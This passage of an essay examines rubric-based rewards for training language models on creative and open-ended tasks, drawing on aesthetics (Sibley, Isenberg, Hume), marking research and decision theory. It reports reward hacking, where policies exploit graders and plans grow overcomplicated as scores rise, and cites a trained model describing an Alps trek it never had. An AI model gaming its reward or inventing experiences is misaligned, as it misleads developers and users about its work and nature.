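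Many of these rubrics depend much more on taste than a criterion about bicarbonate does. In one rubric for a "plain narrative" style, the grader scores voice, ideas and language from 1 to 5. The grader looks for short sentences, concrete detail and restrained emotion, and treats any hint of artificiality as a serious failure. Another rubric has criteria for a genuine emotional connection with the user and for insight that changes how the user sees things. Both rubrics give some guidance about what to look for, but the grader still has to make the difficult judgment.

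Across seven benchmarks, the average score rose from 65.3 to 70.5, above the 68.1 of DeepSeek-V3, a model more than twenty times as large. It rose by 4.1 points on a creative writing benchmark, 4.5 on a broader writing benchmark and 6.2 on one for emotional intelligence. The largest gain, 13 points, was on Judgemark, which tests how well a model judges creative writing. Language models grade the writing benchmarks, so the gains on those benchmarks show that these graders rated the new answers higher.

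*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (Weng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) later reported similar gains of 5.3 and 4.8 points on the same two writing benchmarks, from the same starting model. Its reward combined a rubric with code checks and a separate overall score, so the gains can't be credited to the rubric alone. The result makes it less likely that the earlier gains were a fluke of one training run, but the scores again come from a language model's judgment.

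Huang and colleagues use examples to support their claim that training on rubrics made answers less preachy and "AI-like" and more human. In one, the prompt asks when in life the model has felt most alive. The starting model replies that it has no such moments and turns the question back to the user. The trained model describes a solo trek in the Swiss Alps, where "My body was a symphony of ache" and the ridge was "not a place of danger, but of dialogue." The second answer is more emotional, but the researchers present it as a success for the plain narrative rubric, and it is neither plain nor restrained. It also describes an experience the model can't have had.

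Readers may disagree about that passage, so ratings from many people would be more useful than a few samples. Huang and colleagues say they used human ratings at scale and that standard benchmarks didn't consistently reflect them, but they give no figures for the ratings. If the ratings and the benchmarks diverged, the benchmark gains are weak evidence of what people thought.

Their experiments also suggest that creative rubrics and strict ones conflict. Training only on creativity and empathy rubrics lowered scores on two tests of exact instruction following by about 6 points each. Training only on instruction-following rubrics lowered the emotional intelligence score by 2.2 points. The researchers call this a seesaw effect, and reduced it by training on instructions first and creative tasks later. The final model still lost 1.9 points on IFEval. Weng and colleagues started with the same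 model but had code checks in their reward throughout, and their IFEval score rose by 2.1 points.

The evidence is firmer for factual work. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert describes rubric training as established for skills such as scientific reasoning and factuality, neither of which is a matter of taste.

### Research plans judged by experts

Goel and colleagues had people evaluate their results. They trained models to write research plans, which are hard to verify because the real test of a plan is to carry it out. A language model read published papers and extracted a research goal and a list of criteria from each, and another model selected the ten best criteria for each goal. One goal was to improve the documentation that language models use when they operate software tools. Some of its criteria repeat requirements stated in the goal, such as full automation,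 while others come only from the paper, such as a way to decide when to stop revising.

The grader also had seven general guidelines, including that a plan should be specific, justified and economical. A plan earned credit for a criterion only if the relevant part broke none of the guidelines. In experiments with a smaller policy, plans met 29.7 percent of criteria with both kinds of standard, as judged by Claude Sonnet 4. The figure fell to 20.9 percent when the researchers removed the prompt-specific criteria, and to 19.8 percent when they removed the guidelines, which checked how well a plan handled what it covered.

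In the human study, 25 machine learning experts compared plans from the trained 30-billion-parameter model with plans from the same model before training. The plans covered 100 research goals, with three experts per goal and up to 45 minutes per comparison. The experts preferred the trained model's plan 70 percent of the time and gave its plans an average score of 7.9 out of 10, up from 7.3 before training. They also rated 84 percent of the rubric criteria as at least necessary for a good plan, so the automatic rubric writing seems to have worked well here.

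All three experts agreed on 33 goals, and they favored the trained model on 31 of them. If each expert had independently had a 70 percent chance of favoring the trained model's plan, the result would have been similar, with about 34 unanimous wins and 3 losses. The average improvement is real, but the experts often disagreed about which plan was better for a given goal. Agreement between a panel of three leading language models and the experts' majority view was also low, at 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

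This is the best evidence here that rubric training can produce work that people prefer, though it has limits. Nobody carried out the plans, so the experts were only predicting that the new ones would lead to better results. The comparison was with an untrained model, so it doesn't show whether rubrics did better than direct ratings would have. The experts saw only machine learning plans, and the reported gains of 12 to 22 percent for medicine and other sciences come from language models grading with rubrics.

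The experts' more detailed answers were mixed. They judged the trained model's plans better at meeting the stated requirements 77 percent of the time and more thorough 73 percent of the time, but clearer to carry out only 44 percent of the time and more feasible only 36 percent. The plans had become more complicated, even though the researchers had capped their length at 750 words after early runs produced much longer ones.

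The guideline scores show part of how this problem developed. During training, the plans' scores for economy rose under the grader but fell under Claude Sonnet 4. After about 120 training steps, the overall score also kept rising under the grader but not under Claude. Later plans contained more superfluous detail, which Goel and colleagues think may have led the grader to score them too highly. For the human study, they used the version from step 100, before the overall scores diverged, and the experts still marked it down for unnecessary complexity.

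## Whether taste can be stated as criteria

A better grader might have noticed that the research plans were becoming less economical. But economy, like grace in a sentence, is the kind of quality that some philosophers of art think no list of requirements can define. If they are right, a longer rubric wouldn't have helped.

Applied to rubrics, their argument has three premises:

1. Judgments of taste pick out qualities such as grace, unity or delicacy.
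2. No list of features that people can check without taste is enough to establish that a work has one of these qualities.
3. A useful criterion is one that a grader can check without taste.

It follows that no list of useful criteria is enough to establish that a eulogy is graceful. The British philosopher Frank Sibley defended the claims about taste. The claim about useful criteria comes from the practice of writing rubrics and is the easiest of these claims to doubt.

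### Sibley's case against conditions

Sibley (1959), in *Aesthetic Concepts*, distinguishes two kinds of remark about art. Anyone with normal eyes, ears and intelligence can tell that a novel has many characters and deals with life in a manufacturing town. Noticing that the characters never come to life, or that an episode strikes a false note, takes a further ability, which Sibley calls taste. He uses the word to mean a capacity to notice things, not what a person happens to like.

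Sibley thinks that grace and delicacy depend on ordinary features. A vase is delicate because of its color and its curve, and a good critic can often say which features are responsible. But Sibley denies that anyone can infer the quality from a description of the features. He contrasts delicacy with concepts that do allow this. A figure with four equal sides and four right angles has to be a square. Intelligence has no such definition, but if a person can master facts, marshal evidence and solve chess problems, at some point nobody can deny that she is intelligent. Each of these abilities can count only in favor of intelligence, since nobody is unintelligent because she plays chess well. An offer and an acceptance are enough for a valid contract unless something such as fraud or duress voids it.

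A rubric could handle squareness with a few criteria that an answer must meet, intelligence with a weighted sum and a threshold, and a contract with a sum and vetoes. Sibley claims that delicacy fits none of these patterns. Someone who hears that a vase is pale pink, slightly curving and lightly mottled can believe every word and still wonder whether it is delicate. It might instead be insipid or anemic, since those qualities go with virtually the same features, or it might have no particular character. Sibley remarks that a failed painting in the manner of Degas may share more features with a successful one than either shares with a successful Fragonard.

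He also argues that even if we had a name or a sample for every shade and curve, nobody could state the conditions for the quality. It depends on exactly how these particular colors and shapes combine, he says, and a slight change might determine whether it is present.

Sibley does allow some exceptions, and the most useful one for rubrics is that ordinary features can rule a quality out. If a painting consists solely of one or two bars of very pale blue and gray on a pale fawn ground, it can't be garish. In the same way, a eulogy that copies every sentence from a book of model speeches can't be distinctive, and a program could check for the copying. But the feature has to run through the whole work. A painting can be garish even though much of its color is pale, and a eulogy can borrow a few sentences and still be distinctive. Checkable criteria can therefore exclude some hopeless answers,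 but they don't help much in judging the rest.

Sibley also imagines a man who has no taste and wants to hide it. He works out rules by careful observation for when people call things delicate, and he often says the right thing. But a small change in an object could make his rules fail, and if someone falsely told him that a vase was delicate and "explained" why, he couldn't tell he was being deceived. Sibley thinks the man has only guessed that objects are delicate, without ever seeing that they are.

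This settles the matter for Sibley, who wants to know what it is to grasp the concept, but a reward only has to be right often enough. The man's rules might do quite well at ranking vases made by potters who don't know them. If the potters were paid according to his verdicts, though, they would soon make thin, pale, curving vases that nobody else liked. The argument therefore identifies cases where a checklist is likely to go wrong, and optimization tends to produce more of them, but it doesn't prove that a checklist must be a bad reward. How well a checklist does on ordinary work is an empirical question, which research on simple prediction formulas can help to answer.

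### Asking the grader whether the prose is graceful

Criteria that need no taste have practical advantages. A small model can check them, and different graders should agree on the answer to a plain factual question.

A developer can, however, write "The prose is graceful" as a criterion. The museum curator's rubric already includes "a sense of intrigue and mystery", and one of the rubrics from Huang and colleagues has a criterion for genuine emotional connection. If criteria like these are acceptable, the third premise is false and the argument fails. A response that meets every criterion on a list that includes "The prose is graceful" has graceful prose, provided the grader applies that criterion correctly.

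Taste is hard to state as criteria because a criterion that can be checked without taste misses the quality, and any other leaves the judgment to the grader. For example, a grader can reliably check that a eulogy contains an anecdote about a particular day, but the anecdote may be dull. Requiring the anecdote to be moving addresses the right quality but doesn't help the grader decide what is moving, so the policy learns to write whatever that grader finds moving. Since both criteria have the same format, a sentence with a weight and a yes-or-no verdict, a developer who reads the rubric could easily think that the second defines what counts as moving when it only names the quality.

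Defining the difficult words more fully doesn't remove the problem. *Aesthetic Appraisal*, a philosophical paper that discusses Sibley's view, points out that aesthetic concepts are often definable only through one another. Sibley's example is from Johnson's *Dictionary*, which defines "handsome" as "beautiful with dignity". If a rubric explained that graceful prose is fluent, unforced and well proportioned, the grader would have to make three judgments of taste instead of one.

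That may still be an improvement, since narrower questions helped Viswanathan and colleagues' grader find a fault it had missed. Sibley observes a similar effect in people. Critics often just name a quality ("Notice how nervous and delicate the drawing is"), and listeners who had missed it then see it. An evaluative criterion could work this way on a grader that can recognize clumsy prose but doesn't usually attend to it. Unlike the bicarbonate criterion, it can't supply knowledge that the grader lacks.

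Sibley (2001), in *Aesthetic and Non-Aesthetic*, distinguishes aesthetic judgments, for example that a eulogy is graceful or moving, from purely evaluative verdicts, for example that it is good. A rubric made of evaluative criteria leaves the aesthetic judgments to the grader and adds up weights to produce the verdict. *Why Aesthetic Value Judgements Cannot Be Justified*, a later paper on Sibley's thesis, argues that aesthetic qualities are incommensurable, meaning that they have no common scale, even in very similar works. If so, no weights could be right, and people would have no rational basis for calling one work better than another.

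The paper describes this conclusion as very skeptical, if not paradoxical, and it would count against overall judgments as much as against rubrics. It is also hard to believe in easy cases. If one eulogy is both more graceful and more moving than another, and worse in no respect, nobody needs a common scale to prefer it. The argument has more force when one eulogy is more graceful and the other more moving. Two sensible readers could then choose differently, while a rubric with fixed weights always gives the same result.

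### Reasons as directions for looking

The American philosopher Arnold Isenberg's account of criticism suggests that it would be a mistake for a developer to collect the reasons critics give for their verdicts and turn them into criteria. Avcı (2022), in *On the Defensibility of Aesthetic Judgments in Critical Theories*, describes the view Isenberg opposed, that criticism is an argument with three parts: a verdict (this picture is good), a reason (because it has a certain quality), and a norm (any work with that quality is to that extent good). On this view, the reason doesn't support the verdict without the norm. Isenberg objected that critics have no such norms and don't need them.

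Isenberg's example is the critic Ludwig Goldscheider's description of El Greco's *The Burial of Count Orgaz*. Goldscheider pointed out a wavelike outline along the figures in the lower part of the painting. It rises and falls steeply around a monk, curves around two saints and turns steep again around a priest. Nobody believes that wavy outlines make paintings better. Goldscheider was telling viewers how to look at this one, and if they come to admire it, it is because of what they then see. Isenberg thought that the critic's aim was to bring about a "sameness of vision".

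Rubric writing turns a remark that directs attention to something in a particular work into a general standard. Suppose a neighbor praises a bus driver's eulogy for its story about a purse, and a developer records this as "tells a specific anecdote", with a weight of 1.0. The neighbor was praising that story and the way it was told, but a policy can satisfy the criterion with any specific anecdote. The same risk arises whenever a model derives criteria from a reference answer whose merit doesn't lie in its facts.

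Isenberg probably overstated his case. He claimed that no purely descriptive statement in criticism would lead anyone to say in advance that they would like the work better if the statement were true. Sibley quotes this and calls it highly questionable. Most people would expect to like a eulogy at least a little better if they heard that it got everyone's name right.

His account does suggest that a grader could use a rubric differently, letting the criteria guide what to look for and then judging the answer as a whole. Implicit aggregation works roughly this way, but its success on medical and scientific questions is little evidence that it would work for prose.

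Some qualities may also be missing from a rubric because nobody can put them into words. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi held that people know more than they can tell, and called such knowledge tacit. *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading* (Sadler, 2009), a paper about marking university work, draws on Polanyi to argue that some qualities a marker recognizes may be impossible to articulate, even in principle. People learn to recognize these qualities through experience, and teach others to recognize them by sharing experiences.

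Qualities that can't be stated as criteria could still influence training, because a reader who can't say why one eulogy is better than another can usually pick the better one, and a reward model learns from such picks. Sibley's description of how children learn words like "graceful" involves no rules. Adults point to examples, make comparisons, repeat themselves and gesture. A language model misses some of this, but it has a great many examples. The arguments from Sibley and Polanyi therefore count against lists but leave open whether a machine could acquire something like taste in another way. A skeptic might say that it would only be guessing, like the man with no taste. Its value as a reward depends mainly on how often its guesses match the judgments of discerning readers, especially on answers that a policy has written to score well.

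### When the same feature helps and harms

Sibley notes that regular meter can make one poem powerful and another monotonous. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy defends a similar view about moral reasons, that a consideration in favor of an action in one situation may count against it in another. If this is true of writing, it is a problem for any criterion with a fixed weight, because the weight is set as positive or negative before anyone has read the answer.

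The bus driver's rubric gives 0.3 points for an uplifting last line, which would probably be a flaw in a eulogy for a man who hated fuss but might be exactly right for a cheerful choirmaster. This is a fault in the rubric rather than a limit on what criteria can express. A developer could write a different criterion for each man, which is the purpose of prompt-specific rubrics.

Two speeches about the same man are harder to deal with. Suppose one speaker ends with the story of the purse, and a consoling last line would spoil the effect. Another has spent most of the speech on the driver's final illness, and the family badly needs that line. Whoever writes the rubric can't know whether to reward the line without seeing the speech. A conditional criterion would cover this pair ("if the speech dwells on his illness, it ends with some comfort"), but other speeches would need other conditions.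 "The ending suits what came before" would cover them all, but applying it takes taste. Features that help one speech and hurt another therefore push a rubric toward evaluative criteria, which depend on the grader's judgment.

These cases show that a feature can count in favor of one work and against another, but not how often this happens. Accuracy about the dead man's life is a merit in nearly any eulogy. Sibley himself accepts that slimness and pale color typically count toward delicacy, and denies only that they guarantee it. A reward based on such tendencies can work well as long as the answers remain typical.

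### Beardsley's criteria and Hume's judges

Monroe Beardsley, another American philosopher, agreed that a specific feature can be a merit in one work and a defect in another. Exact perspective is a merit in a Rembrandt etching, he observed, and the lack of it is a merit in a Cézanne still life. But as Avcı explains, he thought that specific merits like these fall under three general merits (unity, complexity and intensity) that count in favor of a work in any art form. A critic can fault a play whose action covers thirty years, for example, because that makes it less unified. Beardsley treated the three as general tendencies, so a work may have a defect and still be good. He defined aesthetic value as a capacity to produce a certain kind of experience, and he counted these features as merits because he thought they make that experience greater.

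Beardsley's theory suits rubric rewards better than Isenberg's because his general criteria could count in the same direction in every rubric. Beardsley also held that a critic's reasons are meant to get people to acknowledge that a poem is good, whether or not they like it, so a judge could in principle apply his criteria without enjoying the work. Isenberg held that a person who hasn't perceived and responded to the work can't fully understand what the critic means.

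However, applying Beardsley's criteria still requires taste. Sibley lists "unified" and "integrated" among his examples of taste terms, and Avcı argues that unity, complexity and intensity are already words of praise. Mentioning buses in every paragraph doesn't make a eulogy unified, and a grader that counted those mentions would be making the tasteless man's mistake. Beardsley may have an answer to the problem of features that are merits in one work and defects in another, but he doesn't offer a criterion that a grader without taste could use. His three merits also probably don't cover everything that matters in a eulogy. Tact toward the widow, for instance, doesn't clearly belong to any of them.

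The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume looked for a standard in the judges rather than in stated criteria. In his essay "Of the Standard of Taste", the responses of good critics set the standard. These critics have sound understanding and a delicate imagination, have practiced in the particular art and compared many works within it, and have rid themselves of prejudice. For a rubric reward, this means accepting that the grader's taste determines the reward, and choosing the grader with great care.

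A language model may do fairly well on practice and comparison, since its training covers more speeches than anyone could read. It does worse on prejudice, because a grader's preference for its own answers is the kind of partiality Hume wanted to exclude. Delicacy of imagination is hard to test unless the tester already knows which works are good. A developer would have to measure a grader's agreement with human readers, and somebody would have to choose those readers. Even well-qualified readers may disagree, especially about qualities like humor.

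### What markers of student work notice

Teachers have more practice than philosophers at applying criteria. Sadler, who worked at Griffith University, compares two ways of marking. In analytic grading, the marker judges each preset criterion separately and combines the results, usually with a formula. In holistic grading, the marker judges the work as a whole, grades it and then explains the grade. When the formula is a weighted sum, analytic grading is almost the same as explicit aggregation.

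Sadler's argument covers work with no single right answer, including essays, designs, performances and clinical consultations. He excludes some technical tasks whose criteria fully define quality. For example, a method for solving a class of problems may need only to be effective, efficient and robust, and direct tests can measure all three. A eulogy belongs with the essays. Medical advice is a mixed case because it includes checkable facts, but his argument still covers consultations.

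He reports that experienced markers often find that their overall view of a work doesn't match its scores on the criteria. Some works seem brilliant to them without being outstanding on every criterion, while others do well on every criterion but seem mediocre. Markers generally trust their overall view more, and they commonly adjust the criterion scores until the total matches the grade they think the work deserves. The completed form then looks like the basis for the grade, although the marker filled it in to justify a grade already chosen.

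Sometimes the marker can say what the criteria missed. A quality that nobody thought to list is crucial to a particular essay, and the marker notices it only while reading. Sadler calls such criteria emergent. A teacher who has promised to use only the published criteria can't consider that quality without breaking the promise. Developers have made no such promise to a policy, and people who write criteria for model outputs do revise them as they read. During a training run, though, a fixed rubric scores far more answers than anyone reads.

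Part of Sadler's explanation is that every list of criteria is only a sample of the possible ones. Published rubrics for written work commonly have 6 to 12 criteria, and he once collected more than 50 from published lists without finding them all. Lengthening a rubric creates other problems. Criteria that seem distinct in advance tend to overlap in use, so the first few account for nearly everything and the rest add little. A weighted sum may then count the same virtue twice. Criteria can also interact, as when an informal tone works only because the argument is rigorous. The number of pairs that might interact rises from 15 with six criteria to 435 with thirty.

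Sadler proposes a strict test of whether a set of criteria is sufficient. Nobody should be able to find or create an outstanding work that doesn't excel on every criterion, or a work that is strong on all of them but not of high quality. The plain eulogy for the bus driver is good but scores only 0.54, so its rubric fails the first part. Reinforcement learning amounts to an automated search for failures of the second part, because it reinforces whatever scores highest.

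Sadler's evidence is suggestive rather than strong. It comes from conversations with academics, and he doesn't estimate how often the mismatches occur. Some of his colleagues recognized a problem only after he had described it in detail, so he may have influenced what they reported. A mismatch also doesn't show which judgment is wrong. Sadler acknowledges that holistic marking has a poor record. Markers tire, drift toward leniency or severity, favor students they like, and mark an average essay down when it follows several excellent ones. He suspects that judgments on separate criteria suffer from at least some of the same faults. He concludes that analytic grading has weaker foundations than its supporters assume, but he doesn't claim to have shown that holistic grading is better.

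### Why teachers use rubrics anyway

Sadler traces marking by criteria to the psychologist Cyril Burt, who proposed it for school compositions in 1920, when the main aim was to get markers to agree. Later defenders also wanted to help students. The subtitle of Stevens and Levi's handbook *Introduction to Rubrics* (2004) lists saving grading time, conveying effective feedback and promoting student learning.

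Sadler sets out the modern defense of grading by stated criteria in five points. Students who know the criteria can shape their work to suit the task. Fixed standards are easier to defend than rankings against classmates. Using the same template for everyone is fair. Students can see how they were graded, and teachers can give useful feedback quickly.

Fairness to students has no real equivalent in training, since an answer can't be treated unfairly. GRPO also scores each answer relative to the others in its group. Transparency and speed still matter, but they benefit the developer instead of the student. The two settings differ most on the first point, that students can shape their work to suit the criteria. A student who does this writes a few essays for a teacher who will probably notice if they become formulaic, while a policy does it across an entire training run, for a grader that may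 have no instruction to check for formulaic answers.

People can still learn from incomplete criteria. Sibley describes how people begin by calling brightly colored pictures gay and lively, before they can pick out the one that is truly vibrant. He regards this crude start as a step toward discernment. A writing teacher's advice to add concrete detail is also incomplete. A beginner follows it, reads the result aloud, sees where the listeners lose interest, and gradually learns when detail helps. The advice works because the beginner gets other evidence about what good writing is.

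During rubric training, a policy usually gets only the reward. It starts with a lot of knowledge from human writing, so a crude criterion may be enough to make it write better than it usually does. This may be partly why experts usually preferred the research plans from Goel and colleagues' trained model, even though a short list of criteria can hardly define a good plan. But the reward kept rising as the plans became overcomplicated, whereas a teacher would have told the student to stop adding detail.

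## What a sum of criteria can and cannot measure

Suppose a grader judged every criterion correctly, including the ones about grace and unity. The training program would still have to combine the verdicts into one number, usually by adding them up. Adding them relies on an assumption that can be false even when every verdict is right.

### What adding up assumes

In a weighted sum, meeting a criterion earns the same credit whatever else the answer contains. Sensory detail that is worth 0.7 points in a solemn eulogy is also worth 0.7 points in a comic one. Decision theorists study choices between options that differ in several respects, such as apartments or job offers, and have worked out when people's preferences fit this pattern. *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM* (multiple criteria decision making), by Bouyssou and Pirlot, treats the additive model as central to this field and also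 reviews non-additive models.

The main condition for a sum of criteria to represent a person's preferences is preferential independence. It requires that, for any group of criteria, the person's ranking of answers that differ only within that group stays the same however the answers do on the other criteria. For example, someone who prefers a eulogy with an anecdote but no sensory detail to one with sensory detail but no anecdote must prefer it whether or not both eulogies end on an uplifting line. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa discussed the condition in a 1976 book. Dyer and Smith (2022), in *Measurable Multiattribute Value Functions*, accept that a sum can represent the person's preferences if the condition holds for every group of criteria.

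The proof also requires some technical conditions, for example that a small gain on one attribute can offset a small loss on another. Yes-or-no criteria don't allow small gains, so for a checklist, independence is necessary but may not be enough. The result concerns only the order of the options. GRPO also uses the sizes of the gaps between rewards, so a sum could rank four eulogies correctly and still give them misleading advantages.

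Texts that violate independence are easy to imagine. In a three-minute version of the bus driver's eulogy, a funny story about the day he took a full bus down the wrong road would alone improve the speech, and so would a quiet account of his last night in the hospital. But with both, the mood would change too abruptly, and the family would like the speech less than one with neither.

| Funny story | Hospital account | Family's ranking | Weighted sum |
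|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | joint first | a |
| no | yes | joint first | b |
| no | no | third | 0 |
| yes | yes | last | a + b |

The family prefers the funny story alone to neither, so its weight, a, must be positive. But they also prefer the hospital account alone to both together, so adding the funny story must lower the sum, which requires a to be negative. No set of weights can therefore reproduce the family's ranking. As the philosophers observed, the same feature can help one work and hurt another, and a single weight can't represent both effects.

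With equal weights, the two best speeches each get a reward of 0.5, the speech with neither feature gets 0, and the speech with both gets 1. Their advantages, in that order, are 0, 0, −1.41 and +1.41. Training therefore reinforces the speech the family liked least and does nothing for the two the family liked best, even though the grader made no mistakes.

A developer who foresees the clash can add a third criterion that deducts three points from a response that contains both features. With weights of 1, 1 and −3, a response scores 1 for either feature alone, 0 for neither and −1 for both, which is the correct ranking. But each clash needs its own criterion, and a general criterion about whether the parts suit one another would need a grader with taste.

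Some dependencies are more predictable. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* gives the example of an answer that shouldn't earn credit for its use of evidence if its facts are wrong. Similarly, a penalty for omitting a medical disclaimer should apply only if the answer gives medical advice. The paper's method has developers record these links for each prompt before training. The program then reduces a criterion's credit when the answer seems to miss another criterion on which it depends:

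qᵢ = pᵢ × Π (qⱼ + (1 − qⱼ)λⱼᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the grader's probability that the answer meets criterion i, and qⱼ is the adjusted probability for each criterion j that i depends on. The factor λ is the share of the credit that remains when j is unmet: 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one, and 0 when criterion i doesn't apply without j. Suppose the grader's probability is 0.9 that a eulogy's anecdote has sensory detail but only 0.2 that the eulogy contains an anecdote. If the anecdote is a strong prerequisite, the adjusted probability for the detail is 0.9 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2), or about 0.32.

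The researchers trained the same small Qwen model with this rule and with an ordinary sum. The rule raised its score from 74.1 to 79.6 on a writing benchmark, from 56.7 to 62.9 on medical questions and from 68.4 to 75.2 on legal ones. A stricter rule that withdrew all credit when a prerequisite failed did worse than the ordinary sum on all three, presumably because one wrong verdict could cancel several right ones. These gains suggest that ignoring dependencies makes training less effective, in writing as well as in medicine and law, though the benchmark scores aren't ratings by readers.

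The method doesn't solve the problem of the funny story, because it can reduce the credit for one criterion only when another is missed. Someone would still have to anticipate the clash and write a penalty for it.

Rossignol, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *Evaluating AI Musical Creativity*, propose measuring value, novelty and surprise separately instead of adding them up, partly because musical properties depend on one another so heavily that a meaningful combined score is hard to define. They also see no guarantee that optimizing a rubric total would make music more creative instead of just better at conforming to the checklist. Their paper is conceptual and doesn't test the measures on listeners. A critic can leave the measures separate, but training with GRPO requires combining them into one number per answer.

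Chen and colleagues cite a proof that for any fixed, finite set of criteria, there is some true reward with which the rubric's score has no correlation, and they call this a mathematical limit of fixed rubrics. The proof shows only that such a reward exists, not that it resembles anyone's opinion of eulogies. A rubric's score can be uncorrelated with that reward and still be a good measure of something else. The proof does support writing new criteria for new tasks, which is already the practice with prompt-specific rubrics.

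### The record of simple formulas

Sums have a surprisingly good record against experts, even though experts can consider every interaction they notice. In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed studies that compared predictions by skilled professionals with predictions by formulas. Dawes updated the argument in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). He concluded that a weighted sum with statistically fitted weights does better than expert intuition at predicting a number, such as a graduate student's grade average, from other numbers. He also defended cruder sums, such as those with equal weights. In the subtitle of an earlier report, *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (1972), Dawes claimed that even "random linear models" are superior to real judges.

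According to that report, formulas fitted to a judge's own predictions instead of to the outcomes also did better than judges. One likely reason is that a formula applies the same standard to every case, unlike the tired or lenient markers Sadler describes.

This is a serious argument for rubrics. Dawes notes that the outcomes in the studies Meehl reviewed included faculty ratings of new PhDs, so formulas have predicted both grades and human opinions. A crude list of criteria for eulogies might therefore predict listeners' reactions better than a grader's single rating out of 10. *From Structure to Validity* also found that reweighting a rubric brought no consistent improvement, which fits the findings on equal weights.

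People still had to choose the predictors for the formulas and code them so that more of each one always tended to be better or always tended to be worse. The funny story can't be coded that way. The choice of predictors matters too. Chen and colleagues describe a study that compared rubric scores with a business's conversion rates, the share of users who did what the business wanted. Some criteria correlated strongly with conversion and others hardly at all, and including the weak ones made the total a worse predictor.

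A bigger limitation for training is that nobody in these studies was trying to score well on the formula. The students earned their grades and test scores before a psychologist entered them into the formula.

In an invented sample of 100 ordinary eulogies, 40 have neither the funny story nor the hospital account, 29 have only the story, 29 have only the account, and 2 have both. If listeners share the family's ranking, an equally weighted sum picks the better speech in 92 percent of the pairs to which it gives different scores, which is excellent by the standards of this research. Its only errors are on pairs that include one of the two speeches with both features, but a policy trained on it would learn to write that kind of speech every time.

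The evidence from Meehl and Dawes is a good reason to trust a sum of criteria for grading texts that people wrote for other purposes, and perhaps for grading a policy's answers early in a training run. This evidence becomes less relevant as the policy's answers become less like the texts on which the sum did well.

### How criteria compare with readers

Dawes could compare a formula's predictions with grades. An essay's rubric score has to be compared with readers' judgments, and readers agree more on some criteria than on others.

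In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*, Park and Han (2026) had three undergraduates majoring in Korean language and literature score 30 argumentative essays in Korean. Students wrote six of the essays, and four language models wrote six each. The rubric had 16 criteria worth 100 points. The models' essays averaged 71.79 points and the students' 53.44. Each model had a higher average than the students, and all three readers scored the models higher.

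Much of the gap came from correctness. Spelling and similar conventions accounted for 4.72 points and an appropriately formal register for another 3.47, together 44.7 percent of the gap. The models' essays received the maximum score in all 72 ratings for spelling and in 70 of 72 for register. The students did better on natural Korean phrasing and on creativity of content, where they scored 4.44 points and the models scored between 0.56 and 2.78, but these advantages were too small to change the total much.

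Park and Han measured agreement on a scale where 1 means that readers gave the same scores. For the average of the three readers, agreement was .821 on the total, but only .405 on creativity of content and .231 on natural phrasing. For a single reader, it was .605 on the total and below .2 on those two criteria. A developer who looked only at agreement on the total would see that it was fairly reliable, but would miss that scores for some of the qualities it was supposed to include were not.

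The study is small, and its readers had helped write the rubric after learning which essays in an earlier batch came from models. They also guessed the source of each essay as they scored it, so their opinion of AI writing may have affected the scores. The low agreement could come from differences in taste, but the coarse scales for creativity and phrasing may also have contributed. Nobody had trained the models on this rubric, so the gap isn't a result of optimizing for its score.

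It does suggest a problem for training on such a rubric. When every answer in a group gets full marks for spelling and register, those points cancel out of the advantages, just as the bus driver's job and anecdote did. The criteria that still separate the answers would include creativity and phrasing, on which these readers agreed least. A grader would still judge them, and the policy would learn that grader's preferences.

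In 2024, Tuhin Chakrabarty and colleagues tested whether language models can apply criteria of this kind as experts do, using 14 yes-or-no tests of creativity in short stories. Expert readers found that stories by professional writers passed far more of the tests than stories by language models. When language models applied the same tests, none agreed with the experts more than chance would predict. Those graders are now several generations old, so the result is mostly of historical interest.

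A more recent validation looks much more favorable to the graders. In *R2-Write*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models to criticize and revise their own drafts, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write the rubrics. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 graded an answer to each of 100 cases, half of them creative writing and half reports. Three human experts agreed with 90.3 percent of the evaluations overall and 89.3 percent of those for creative writing.

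But the experts read each grader's score and reasons and said whether they agreed, rather than rating the texts themselves. This test is much easier to pass than matching a score that a person has given independently. If a story could reasonably get a 6 or an 8, an expert who would have given it a 6 may well accept a well-argued 8. The figure is useful evidence that the graders' evaluations are plausible, but it doesn't measure how often the graders and the experts would prefer the same story.

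Liu and colleagues also point out that the three graders gave similar average scores, such as 7.35, 7.05 and 7.25 out of 10 for general quality. Similar averages don't show that graders agree about particular texts, since two graders could rank the same stories in opposite orders and still have identical averages.

Malaquias Junior, Bonás and colleagues (2026) compared graders more directly in *Prosa*. They tested 16 language models on 1,000 real conversations with Brazilian users, chosen so that a grader could verify the result. When three graders used the checklist as guidance and scored each answer from 1 to 10, they placed only 7 of the 16 models in the same position. When the graders instead gave a verdict on each criterion and a program added these up, all three produced the same ranking. The researchers had first removed about a third of the criteria, partly based on the same graders'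 verdicts, which made agreement more likely. Without this step, 14 positions still matched.

Itemized scoring evidently makes graders more consistent with one another, as Burt hoped it would for teachers. But consistent graders can still be wrong, and *Prosa* doesn't compare its rankings with people's. Chen and colleagues report a much worse result from JudgmentBench, a benchmark of legal work. Ranking answers by rubric score gave a correlation of 0.150 with their order of quality, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. Comparing answers in pairs gave 0.908. The two methods differ in more than the rubric, since it is often easier to say which of two memos is better than to score each one. Even so, 0.150 is very low for a professional task where many of the requirements can be written down.

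### The format of a rubric and its content

These comparisons usually change several things at once, since a checklist may differ from an overall judgment in its requirements as well as its format. Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, separated requirements from format in a factual task. They built 12 artificial cloud computing systems with known security problems and collected 24 correct reports on them and 48 with a planted error. A report had to pass every check to be accepted.

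The grader's acceptance of correct reports depended much more on what the checks asked for than on their format. With a checklist of six checks that a person had written for each system, the grader accepted 95.8 percent of the correct reports. With the same six checks in a paragraph to be read as a whole, it accepted 97.9 percent. With twelve checks written by a language model, it accepted 4.2 percent in either format. The grader caught every planted error in all of these conditions, and two other graders gave similar results with the checklists.

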